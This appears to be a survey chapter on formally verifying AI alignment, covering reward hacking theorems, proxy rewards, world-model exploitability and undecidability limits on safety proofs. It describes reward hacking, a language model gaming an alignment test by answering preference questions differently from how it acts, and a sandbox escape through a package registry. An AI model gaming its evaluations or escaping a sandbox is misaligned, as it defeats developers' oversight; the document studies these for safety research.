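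### Checking alignment without identifying the reward

A developer may not need to find the exact reward function. Brown, Schneider, Dragan and Niekum (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, ask instead whether a robot's behaviour is good enough by a person's standards. Let $V^*_R(s)$ be the best expected total reward from state $s$ under the person's reward $R$, and let $V^{\pi}_R(s)$ be the amount that the robot's policy $\pi$ earns. The robot is *$\varepsilon$-value aligned* if

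$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi}_R(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, the robot has to behave optimally by the person's standards, but it may still have a different reward function.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route that lasts 10 minutes and involves 3 near misses, or a slow one that lasts 14 minutes and involves 1. The person counts each minute as a cost of 1 and each near miss as a cost of 4. The fast route costs her $10 + 12 = 22$ and the slow one $14 + 4 = 18$, so she prefers the slow one. If the robot assigns a positive cost $a$ to a minute and $b$ to a near miss, it chooses the slow route whenever

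$$14a + b < 10a + 3b, \quad\text{that is,}\quad b > 2a.$$

The robot does not have to share her exact costs. One question about which route it prefers is enough to check this inequality, and therefore its alignment in this environment. More routes add more inequalities, but Brown and colleagues show how to derive an exact test from them. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across infinitely many environments.

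The exact test requires strong assumptions. The person must know her own reward function, and the robot must be rational, choosing optimally according to its own reward. Both reward functions must be weighted sums of the same known features, such as minutes and near misses. The tester also needs a way to learn about the robot's reward, either by inspecting it or by asking about the robot's values or preferences, and the answers must reflect the reward it acts on.

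This result does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's because they allow any planner and any reward, while Brown and colleagues fix the robot's planner in advance and limit its rewards to a known family. For a tester who can only watch what the robot does in selected states, Brown and colleagues offer heuristic tests, which a misaligned robot may pass. When the person cannot write down her reward function, the tester has to estimate it from her preferences, which brings back the problem of inferring what she wants. Brown and colleagues tried such approximate tests in simple grid worlds and a driving simulation.

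The assumptions are hard to justify for current language models. Nobody has shown that such a model maximises a weighted sum of features that its developers could list. A model may also pick the slow route when asked which it prefers but take the fast one when it acts, especially if its training rewarded good answers to such questions. The model could then game the alignment test, which is itself a specification.

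## When optimising a proxy reward can never harm the true one

A logical formula accepts or rejects a behaviour, while a reward function gives it a score, and training looks for policies with higher scores. The *true reward* is the reward function that would express the developer's intention exactly, and the *proxy reward* is the one that training uses. If a developer could prove that a policy that does better on the proxy never does worse on the true reward, she could let training increase the proxy as much as possible.

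The results in this section all assume that a true reward exists, even if nobody can write it down. This is a substantial assumption, because there are rankings of policies that no ordinary reward function can express.

### Hackable pairs and the cleaning robot

A policy may choose its actions partly at random, so researchers compare policies by the total reward they earn on average. For two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$, write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average totals that policy $\pi$ earns. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the two rewards *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

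$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* if no such pair exists. Ties are allowed, so a change of policy that raises an unhackable proxy may leave the true reward unchanged.

Two kinds of proxy are always unhackable. An *equivalent* proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, which requires the developer to have captured the true ranking completely. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy the same score, so training can't use it to improve the policy. Skalse and colleagues asked whether a proxy that is neither equivalent nor trivial can be both unhackable and useful.

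Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values the rooms equally, so the true reward is $(1,1,1)$, one point for each clean room. She might try to simplify this reward by leaving rooms out.

| What the robot does | True reward (1,1,1) | Proxy (1,0,0) | Proxy (1,1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans only the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans the bedroom and the kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
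| Cleans the attic with probability 0.9, and the kitchen for certain | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The proxy $(1,0,0)$ is hackable, because it favours cleaning only the attic over cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner prefers the reverse. The proxy $(1,1,0)$ is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. To raise this proxy, the robot must clean at least one more room out of the attic and the bedroom. In exchange it can lose at most the kitchen, which is worth one point, so the true reward never falls.

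Skalse and colleagues suggest as an intuition that leaving details out is safe if the omitted details together matter less than any single remaining one. This can fail when the remaining rooms have different values. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 0.8, and the proxy omits only the kitchen. The proxy scores cleaning the bedroom (1.5) higher than cleaning the attic and the kitchen (1), but their true values are 1.5 and 1.8. Leaving details out is safe if the omitted reward can never outweigh a difference between two scores on the proxy.

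If the robot may act at random, such differences can be as small as one likes. In the last row of the table, the robot cleans the attic nine times out of ten and always cleans the kitchen. If it switches to always cleaning the attic and nothing else, the proxy $(1,1,0)$ rises from 0.9 to 1 and the true reward falls from 1.9 to 1. So allowing random behaviour makes this proxy hackable too.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

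The same thing happens in every finite environment. For a policy $\pi$, let the *visit count* $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the average number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions counting less. Then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

so the average reward is a weighted sum of the visit counts, with the rewards as weights. For the cleaning robot, the counts that matter are the three probabilities of cleaning each room.

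Call a set of policies *open* if every policy in it can change all its action probabilities slightly, in every state, without leaving the set. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers any set of policies that contains an open set. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The argument, slightly rearranged, goes like this:

1. Small changes to the action probabilities can move the visit counts a little way in any direction that the environment permits. (This takes some work to prove.)
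2. Among these directions, each non-trivial reward has one in which it rises fastest. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be those directions for $R_1$ and $R_2$, each of length 1, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between them.
3. Move the visit counts a little in the direction $d = u_1 - u_2$. The reward $R_1$ changes in proportion to $u_1 \cdot d = 1 - \cos\varphi$, and $R_2$ in proportion to $u_2 \cdot d = \cos\varphi - 1$.
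4. Unless $\varphi = 0$, the first of these numbers is positive and the other negative, so the policies before and after the move form a hackable pair.
5. If $\varphi = 0$, the rewards $J_1$ and $J_2$ differ only by a positive factor and a constant, so they rank all policies the same way.

For the true reward $(1,1,1)$ and the proxy $(1,1,0)$, the direction $d$ is about $(-0.13, -0.13, 0.58)$. The robot cleans the kitchen more often and the other rooms slightly less often, much as in the table.

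Considering only near-optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still contain open sets. An unhackable proxy therefore has to rank every pair of policies the same way the true reward does. A developer who could prove this would already know the true reward, up to changes that don't affect the ranking.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task can't be safe to optimise unless it also encodes people's broader values, which goes further than the theorem. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one, but training may never make that change. A robot that maximises the proxy $(1,1,0)$ cleans the attic and the bedroom every time and earns a true reward of at least 2. Its true reward would fall during training only if it had started higher, for instance because the robot cleaned every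 room nine times out of ten, and the robot had then stopped cleaning the kitchen for some reason other than the proxy.

They acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. A dishwashing robot's proxy gives no credit for solving climate change, which makes the proxy and the true reward a hackable pair, but nobody expects the robot to find that option during training. They also cite an experiment by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), who built flawed proxies by hand in nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

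The theorem also doesn't apply directly to large neural networks. An open set of policies requires the freedom to adjust every action probability in every state independently. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are texts it might have to continue, so the policies it can represent do not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show by example that some infinite policy sets that contain no open set allow useful unhackable proxies and others don't. Such proxies therefore remain possible in theory for language models. But a pair of rewards is hackable if even one small change to the parameters raises one reward and lowers the other, and that is hard to rule out with billions of parameters.

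### Finite sets of policies

Useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite set of policies, provided the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line. The 2022 paper required only that at least two policies have different visit counts, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needed the stronger condition. The corrected theorem says that for any such set and any reward $R_1$, some non-trivial reward $R_2$ is unhackable with respect to $R_1$ without being equivalent to it.

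The condition matters because a reward can order the points on a line in only two ways, forwards or backwards, unless it scores them all the same. Suppose a robot's only policies are to clean the attic never, half the time or always. Every reward either rises with more cleaning, falls or stays the same, so every proxy is equivalent to the true reward, hackable or trivial. Two points always lie on a line, so the original statement fails for every set of exactly two such policies.

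When the points don't lie on a line, the proof gradually changes $R_1$ into $-R_1$ along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Every comparison between policies is reversed by the end, and each must become a tie before it reverses. Because there are finitely many policies, there is a first moment at which two policies that $R_1$ ranks differently become tied. The reward at that moment is unhackable with respect to $R_1$ because no comparison has reversed yet, and the new tie means it is not equivalent to $R_1$.

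This construction starts from the true reward, $R_1$. A developer can therefore use it to find an unhackable proxy only if she already knows $R_1$, in which case she doesn't need a proxy.

### Imperfect world models

An agent that plans ahead needs a *world model*, which predicts the state that each action will lead to. Even with the right reward, an error in the world model can make a bad plan look good. If a delivery robot's world model shows a closed bridge as open, the robot will choose the bridge over the longer road. Verification has the same problem when its environment model $E$ is wrong.

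*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this failure by analogy with hackability. Two world models are *exploitable* if, under the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper's main theorem, also analogous, is that on any set of policies that contains an open set, two non-trivial world models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically.

The 2022 proof doesn't work here because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of the rewards but not of the transition probabilities. The new proof relies on the average reward being a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities, which gives it a well-defined slope in every direction. If the two world models' directions of steepest improvement differ at some policy in the open set, some small step raises the reward under one model and lowers it under the other. If the directions coincide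 throughout that set, the two models must agree about all policies, because such functions are smooth. The 2022 theorem follows as a special case.

The corrected theorem on finite sets has no such counterpart. The paper gives an example with two states, two actions and three policies in which no pair of world models is both unexploitable and non-equivalent. Whatever the transition probabilities are, one policy earns the maximum, one earns nothing, and the third falls in between. Every world model therefore ranks the policies the same way, and there is nothing to exploit, although the paper describes the example as exploitation persisting in finite sets. Whether some condition would guarantee useful unexploitable pairs on finite sets remains open.

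The paper also offers a positive result for developers who can tolerate small reversals. Suppose that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and that for every state and action the two models' probabilities for any event at the next step differ by at most $\delta$. Let $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. Then a policy's average total reward differs between the two models by at most

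$$B = h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\,\delta}.$$

If the models rank two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than $\varepsilon$, the errors for those two policies add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so $B$ must be greater than $\varepsilon$. Planning therefore cannot produce such reversals when $h$ is small enough that $B \le \varepsilon$.

If $\varepsilon = 1$, the most that one step can earn, the longest safe horizon is 11 steps when $\delta = 0.01$ and 101 steps when $\delta = 0.0001$. Making the world model a hundred times more accurate therefore lets the agent plan only about nine times as far. The guarantee assumes that the reward is right and that someone can bound the model's error in every state, including states the agent has never visited.

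### Stopping before the true reward falls

The angle $\varphi$ from the proof of the main theorem also measures how far a proxy is from the true reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used it to study a common pattern in which the true reward rises at first and then falls as training continues to raise the proxy. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.)

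Suppose, for example, that the robot has an hour to divide between the attic, the kitchen and standing idle. The proxy reward is 2 for an hour in the attic, 1 for an hour in the kitchen and 0 for idling, while the true reward is 1, 2 and 0. The robot starts by giving each option 20 minutes, and training always changes the split in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

At first, training replaces idle time with attic time. Kitchen time stays the same because the kitchen's proxy reward is exactly the average of the three options. When no idle time is left, the robot spends 40 minutes in the attic and 20 in the kitchen, and the true reward has risen from 1 to 1.33. After that, the proxy can rise only if the robot replaces kitchen time with attic time. It ends up spending the whole hour in the attic, and the true reward falls back to 1.

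Karwowski and colleagues tested for this pattern using randomly drawn pairs of rewards in small simulated environments, including grids and randomly generated ones. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases. They describe the effect as common but not universal, which fits this figure better than their earlier claim that it occurs "with high probability". Random rewards may also be a poor guide to the proxies that developers choose deliberately.

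Their stopping rule needs an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Given that bound, the true reward can fall during a training step only if the angle between the step and the proxy's direction is greater than $90^\circ - \theta$. Training should therefore stop when the next step would have to exceed that angle.

In the example, the proxy and the true reward are 60 degrees apart, so with $\theta = 60^\circ$ the rule allows steps within 30 degrees of the proxy. Turning idle time into attic time is at 0 degrees to the proxy, so the rule allows it. Swapping kitchen time for attic time is at 60 degrees, which the rule forbids, so training stops at the split of 40 and 20 minutes, just before the true reward would fall.

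The rule can also stop too early. If the true reward had been 3 for the attic and 1 for the kitchen, it would have been only 11 degrees from the proxy, and continuing to optimise would have raised the true reward from 2.33 to 3. The developer can't tell these cases apart, so the rule has to protect against the worse one. In the tests by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

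The bound $\theta$ depends on the unseen true reward, so it can't be determined from the proxy alone. Estimating it means inferring what people want from what they do or say, which is ambiguous evidence. Computing the angles also requires knowing how the environment responds to every action. The rule dates from 2023, and later work has mostly looked for guarantees that depend on data a developer could collect.

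### When a learned reward is accurate on average

Developers of language models usually derive the proxy reward from human judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of outputs, a program learns a reward that agrees with their comparisons, and the language model is then trained to increase that reward. The developer can measure how often the learned reward is wrong on outputs it was not trained on, and a low error rate seems to justify optimising the reward.

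Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward can have a low average error and still lead to a large loss of true reward when it is optimised. Suppose an assistant chooses one action from a long list, and each action has a true reward between 0 and 1. The best action is worth 0.9 and one harmful action is worth 0. The learned reward is correct for every action except the harmful one, which it scores as 1. If the harmful action makes up one in 10,000 of the examples, the average error is only 0.0001. But an assistant that maximises the learned reward will choose the harmful action every time, and get a true reward of 0 instead of 0.9.

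Their result also shows that, for a given source of data, a sufficiently low error guarantees a small loss. In the example, suppose every action makes up at least a share $p$ of the data and the average error is at most $\varepsilon$. Then the learned reward is wrong about any one action by at most $\varepsilon/p$, and the assistant loses at most $2\varepsilon/p$. With $p = 1/10{,}000$, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires an average error of at most 0.000005. A language model can produce so many different outputs that most have a share of practically zero, and then no achievable error is low enough to guarantee a small loss.

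This guarantee assumes nothing about the form of the true reward, but it assumes that the human judgements reflect that reward and that the data cover everything the system might do. Fluri and colleagues showed that similar failures can still occur with the usual precaution, which is to penalise the system during training for moving away from its starting policy.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

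How much that precaution can achieve depends on how the proxy relates to the true reward under the starting policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a *base policy* visits. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns.

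One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But self-driving cars that maximise average speed can block a slip road, which keeps the cars on the motorway moving quickly while others wait to join.

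This definition is less demanding than unhackability, because the two rewards may differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches. It also supports a guarantee, and the reasoning behind it is short. Rescale both rewards so that under the base policy each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $r$ be their correlation. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. Let $\Delta P$ and $\Delta T$ be the changes in the average proxy and true reward when a new policy replaces the base policy. The change in the average error is unknown, but it can't be larger than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where

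$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\bigl(\mu_{\text{new}}(s,a) - \mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\bigr)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

and $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of its time that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. It follows that

$$\Delta T \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Bigl(\Delta P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Bigr).$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and $\chi^2 = 0.25$, the amount subtracted is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. A policy that raises the proxy by more than 0.3 standard deviations is then certain to be better than the base policy. A weaker correlation raises that threshold.

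The formula gives no guarantee if the new policy does something that the base policy never does, because $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is 0 there and $\chi^2$ is infinite. Human players of CoastRunners probably scored more points when they made more progress, but few of them would have spent the race circling in a lagoon, so a guarantee based on their play would not have covered the boat that circled there.

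Developers who train language models from human feedback usually penalise a different quantity, which compares the two policies' action probabilities and ignores where the actions lead. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising $\chi^2$ instead. In their four realistic settings (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a language model), penalties based on the states and actions visited gave a higher true reward than training without a penalty. The $\chi^2$ penalty was usually less sensitive to the penalty's strength than the alternative.

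The developer has to know the true reward's correlation with the proxy under the base policy. She could estimate this by having people score a sample of the base policy's behaviour, which is much easier than obtaining an angle over all possible policies, but she also needs a base policy worth staying close to.

### Repairing a proxy with comparisons

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a method for cases without a good base policy. The developer writes a proxy, and training finds a policy that maximises it. People then compare runs of this policy with runs of a *reference policy*, which need not be very good, and a program learns a correction to add to the proxy. Training restarts with the corrected reward, and the cycle repeats.

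According to the theorem, a trained policy that stays the same from one round to the next earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. People have already compared such a policy's runs with the reference policy's runs, and the corrected reward agrees with all of those comparisons. Because the policy is optimal under the corrected reward, people can't have preferred the reference policy's run in any of them.

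Corollaries state that the corrected reward is then unhackable under both Skalse and colleagues' definition and Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, which is stricter, the result covers only two policies, the trained one and the reference, so it doesn't rule out that more training on the same corrected reward would lead to a worse policy. In the insulin setting, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that longer training on the repaired reward did eventually reduce performance.

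The theorem also requires people to compare every possible pair of runs without mistakes, judging each run only by how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour under the true reward. Each round of training must find an optimal policy. Nothing guarantees that the policy will ever stop changing.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that the theorem covers the version they tested, but their simulated comparisons contained random errors and depended on total reward, so the theorem's assumption did not hold. The experimental results are still encouraging. In four environments, the method produced policies that beat the reference policy, and it matched or outperformed every alternative within the number of comparisons allowed. One alternative, penalising departures from the reference policy as Laidlaw and colleagues propose, used no comparisons and did worse. Each result is an average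 over three training runs.

### Is reward hacking inevitable under finite evaluation?

The guarantees above all require some knowledge of the true reward. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a broader negative claim. They argue that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into aspects of quality that its evaluation does not cover, whatever the training method. They derive this from axioms that, in their view, no alignment researcher should deny:

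- The quality of the agent's work has $N \ge 2$ dimensions, such as accuracy and readability.
- The evaluation reports only $K$ dimensions, where $K < N$.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
- With $T$ tools, the number of dimensions grows roughly with $T^2$, because pairs of tools can interact.

The claim that quality has several dimensions is hard to dispute, although the analyst decides how to count them. The limit on effort is also realistic, and the argument depends on it, because an agent with unlimited effort could do everything well.

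The axiom about finite evaluation doesn't lead to hacking by itself. The cleaning robot's work has three dimensions, one for each room. If the evaluator reports only the total number of clean rooms, then $K = 1$ and $N = 3$. That total is the owner's true reward, so a robot that maximises it is not hacking. In Wang and Huang's model, the developer's objective is always a weighted sum of the dimensions, so an evaluator that reports the sum satisfies the axiom and causes no distortion. They object to single-score evaluators because the agent can change its work in many ways without affecting the score, but if the score equals the objective, those changes don't affect the objective either.

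The axiom that effort responds to evaluation is also weaker than what the proof uses. An additional assumption, outside the numbered axioms, specifies what the agent maximises. If the developer gives dimension $i$ the weight $w_i$ and the evaluation gives it the weight $r_i$, the agent behaves as if its own weight were

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers dimension } i,\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not,}\end{cases}$$

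where $\lambda$, strictly between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation rather than the developer's objective drives the agent. Compared with the developer, the agent therefore gives every uncovered dimension less weight than any covered one, by assumption. The proof adds only the step from relative weight to effort: with a limited budget and diminishing returns, an agent spends less on what it weighs less.

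Suppose two dimensions matter equally, the evaluation covers one of them with $r_1 = 1$, and $\lambda = 0.5$. The agent then gives the covered dimension a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0.5. If quality is the square root of effort, the agent puts 80 percent of its effort into the covered dimension, although an even split would be best. The theorem is correct for such agents. Wang and Huang credit its core to the economists Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who showed that workers shift effort towards tasks that are easy to measure. Whether trained AI systems fit the assumed weights is an empirical question. A coding assistant that has learned from its tests to write careful code may also write more readable code, even though no test checks readability. Wang and Huang accept that such links between dimensions weaken the effect, but argue that they don't remove it.

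Wang and Huang use their axiom about tools to reach their most alarming conclusion, that hacking grows without limit as agents gain tools. If the number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools, and the evaluation budget grows more slowly, the share of dimensions that the evaluation covers falls towards zero. They infer from their earlier theorem that harm must then grow, but that theorem doesn't show that harm increases as coverage falls.

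In the paper's own model, the share of achievable value lost can shrink as uncovered dimensions are added. With the numbers from the example, one covered dimension and all dimensions equally important, the agent loses 5.1 percent with two dimensions, 3.5 percent with ten and 0.5 percent with a hundred. The agent's weights on the uncovered dimensions are all too low by the same factor, so its priorities are nearly right when almost every dimension is uncovered. These axioms therefore do not prove that an agent with many tools will hack more, though it may well be harder to evaluate.

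Wang and Huang treat full coverage, where the evaluation covers every dimension ($K \ge N$), as a case outside their framework. They consider it possible in formal verification but unrealistic for general AI. By their formula, full coverage would not be enough, because the agent still divides its effort wrongly if the evaluation's weights $r_i$ are not proportional to the developer's.

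## What undecidability theorems rule out and what they leave open

A developer with an adequate specification still has to show that her system meets it. A theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936 implies that no computer program can do this for every system. Several recent papers are wrong to conclude from this that nobody can verify the safety of an advanced AI system.

### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

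A program *halts* if it eventually stops. The *halting theorem* is the result that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program halts. If such a program $D$ existed, someone could write a program $G$ that runs $D$ on $G$'s own text and does the opposite of what $D$ outputs. If $D$ outputs "halts", $G$ loops forever, and if $D$ outputs "runs forever", $G$ stops, so $D$ is wrong about $G$ either way. A yes-or-no question is *undecidable* if no program answers it correctly in every case.

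*Rice's theorem* extends this to almost every question about what programs compute. If a property depends only on which outputs a program returns for which inputs, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can determine, for every program, whether that program has the property. An example is the property "always returns a sorted list". The theorem doesn't apply to "is less than 100 lines long", which concerns the program's text and is easy to check.

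Safety often depends on what a program does along the way, as well as on what it returns. A sorting program that deletes a file and then returns the right list computes the same function as one that leaves the file alone. Kang and Kim therefore don't rely on Rice's theorem but use a direct argument like the one in its textbook proof. Suppose the forbidden act is deleting a certain file. For any machine $M$, let $P_M$ be the program that does the following:

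1. Simulate $M$ without touching any file.
2. If the simulation ends, delete the file.

$P_M$ is safe exactly when $M$ never halts. A program that could distinguish every safe program from every unsafe one could therefore determine whether any machine $M$ halts, by examining $P_M$. The halting theorem rules this out. Computer scientists call such an argument a *reduction*.

The reduction assumes that simulating $M$ neither violates the specification nor prevents a later violation. This assumption holds for a rule against deleting files but not for a time limit. If a program must stop within a thousand steps, the simulation itself can exceed the limit, and anyone can check a given run by counting a thousand steps.

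Even a very short program can be hard to judge. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for a number that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem, is true. There is no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program will pass any test that anyone can practically run.

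### One example or a proof

One input on which a program violates its specification after some number of steps is enough to show that the program is unsafe, and anyone can confirm the violation by running the program. Showing that no violation exists requires a proof, because the claim covers every input and every number of steps.

Logicians call a statement $\Sigma_1$ if it claims that some object passes a check that always finishes, and $\Pi_1$ if it claims that every object does. "This program has an exploit" is $\Sigma_1$, and so is "this theorem has a proof". An attacker and a mathematician are both looking for a single object that a computer can check. A defender wants to prove the $\Pi_1$ statement that no exploit exists.

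Kang and Kim asked whether a very good guesser of attacks would change this. In their setup, a language model or other computer program proposes attacks on the program being checked, and a checker runs each one. The answer is "unsafe" if an attack works and "no violation found" if none has worked after a set number of attempts. They prove that for every guesser and every limit on attempts, the answer is "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs.

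To prove this, suppose there were only finitely many such programs. One could list them in a table and change the answer for each to "unsafe". The corrected procedure would be right about every program, which is impossible by the reduction. The argument doesn't depend on how the guesser works, so it applies equally to a blind search and to a model trained on every known exploit. A better guesser finds more exploits within the same limit, but its failure to find one still doesn't prove that none exists.

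This result concerns a search for violations. The same guesser can instead search for a proof of safety, and finding one settles the $\Pi_1$ statement for every input at once. Kang and Kim acknowledge this, but note that there is no way to know in general when to give up the search, and that some safe programs have no safety proof in a given theory.

They also consider whether a developer can avoid the problem with a sandbox, which blocks forbidden acts while a program runs. She then doesn't need to prove anything about the program, but she needs to know that every way out of the sandbox passes through the part that does the blocking. That is also a statement about all cases, but it may be much easier to prove because she designs the sandbox herself and can keep it simple. In the July 2026 escape, the package registry was a way out that nothing blocked.

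### A particular program can still have a proof

A particular program can sometimes be proved safe even though no procedure decides every program. For example, a counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, forever, and the specification is that its value never equals 7. Running the counter can't prove this because it never halts, but an invariant can. The value is always even, because 0 is even and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. Since 7 is odd, the counter never reaches it.

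The invariant must exclude 5 as well as 7, because a step can turn 5 into $5 + 2 = 7$. "The value is not 7" is therefore too weak. By the halting theorem, no program can find a suitable invariant for every safe program. But a person or a language model can still find one for this program, and a programmer can write a program with an invariant in mind. Kang and Kim therefore recommend designing any system that contains an AI agent so that its safety is proved before deployment, rather than looking for a proof afterwards.

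The safety of a single program cannot be undecidable in this sense. The right answer is either "safe" or "unsafe", and a program that just prints that answer decides the question, even if nobody knows which answer is right. Only questions about infinitely many cases can be undecidable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) nevertheless infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI system will behave undecidably and unpredictably.

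A system that can run arbitrary programs raises a separate question for each program it might be given, and no procedure answers them all. But other questions about such a system can be easy. For example, a programming language can express any computation a computer can perform and still have no instruction that affects files. An interpreter for that language provably never deletes a file, whatever program it runs.

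### Does generality or self-modification rule out proof?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify the safety of a general AI system infallibly, completely and in a reasonable time. The argument assumes that a general system can compute whatever a computer can, that safety is a property of the function it computes, and that the verifier must handle every such system. Rice's theorem then rules out such a verifier. But a developer needs to verify only her own system, which she can design to make a proof easier.

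Real computers have finite memory, so Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to them. Gumbau Mezquita grants that safety is decidable for any one finite system, because someone could in principle search all its states, but argues that a guarantee has to hold for all possible finite hardware, since a system that modifies itself might end up with any configuration. Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure.

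This again concerns a procedure for all statements, and some particular statements about all finite machines are easy to prove. On an 8-bit machine, the counter goes from 254 back to 0. With any other number of bits, it also returns to 0 after the largest even number, so one argument shows that it never reaches 7 on any of these machines. But the argument depends on how the hardware counts. If a counter wrapped around after 8, so that $8 + 2$ gave 1, it would continue through 3 and 5 to 7.

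Gumbau Mezquita then considers systems that rewrite themselves. An update rule turns each program into its next version. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether an update will leave its safety status unchanged. This is Rice's theorem applied to a new property. A corollary goes further and claims that:

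- no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will still be safe after its next update
- lasting safety can have a certificate only once the system stops changing what it computes.

Neither claim follows from the theorem, and a small example contradicts both. In this example, a program is safe if it returns an even number for every input. The update rule compares the program's answers to inputs 0 and 1. If they are equal, the next version adds 2 to every answer, and if they differ, it adds 1. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions. If a program is already known to be safe, running it on those two inputs shows whether the next version will be safe. A program that always returns 0 becomes one that always returns 2, then 4, and so on, so it never stops changing and every version is provably safe.

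The paper also argues that supervision by other AI systems cannot help. A supervisor weaker than the system it supervises would see only part of the system's behaviour, and an equally powerful one would need its own supervisor. This argument overlooks supervisors that check proofs. A proof checker can be much simpler than the program the proof is about, and a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. The paper's theorem that a system can always evade a bounded verifier applies only to verifiers that judge behaviour on finitely many inputs.

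### A gatekeeper that reads the code

Pérez-Acle draws narrower conclusions from a setup in which an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper reads each one before deciding whether it may run. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one listing permitted programs and the other forbidden ones. It may apply an entry only with a certificate, which is evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The question is whether every program can have a certificate in the correct rulebook.

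| Requirement | Can every violation have a certificate? | Can every compliant program have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden act | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged over a fixed number of steps and requests | Yes | Yes |

A gatekeeper can see a violation of the first requirement when it happens, but may not be able to see a leak. Suppose a secret has two possible values, and a program publishes "0" for one and nothing for the other. If the program hasn't published anything yet, the gatekeeper can't tell whether it never will or is just slow. The gatekeeper also can't tell whether a request that has had no answer so far will ever get one.

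For any rulebook that certifies only safe programs, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook does not certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden act if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, it would be certifying an unsafe program, which contradicts the assumption. So no certificate exists, and the program searches forever without performing the forbidden act. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking procedure. For four simple checkers, the construction added fewer than 950 characters.

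The theorem applies if programs may run without a time limit, the requirement concerns what they visibly do, and every verdict needs checkable evidence. A real machine has limited time and memory, which makes every question decidable, but deciding it may take an impractical amount of computation. A program with $T$ steps in which to act can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verdict implies. A gatekeeper that is always right must therefore take about $T$ steps on some programs, which is as long as running them. For programs that use $m$ bits of memory and have no time limit, the worst case takes about $2^m$ steps.

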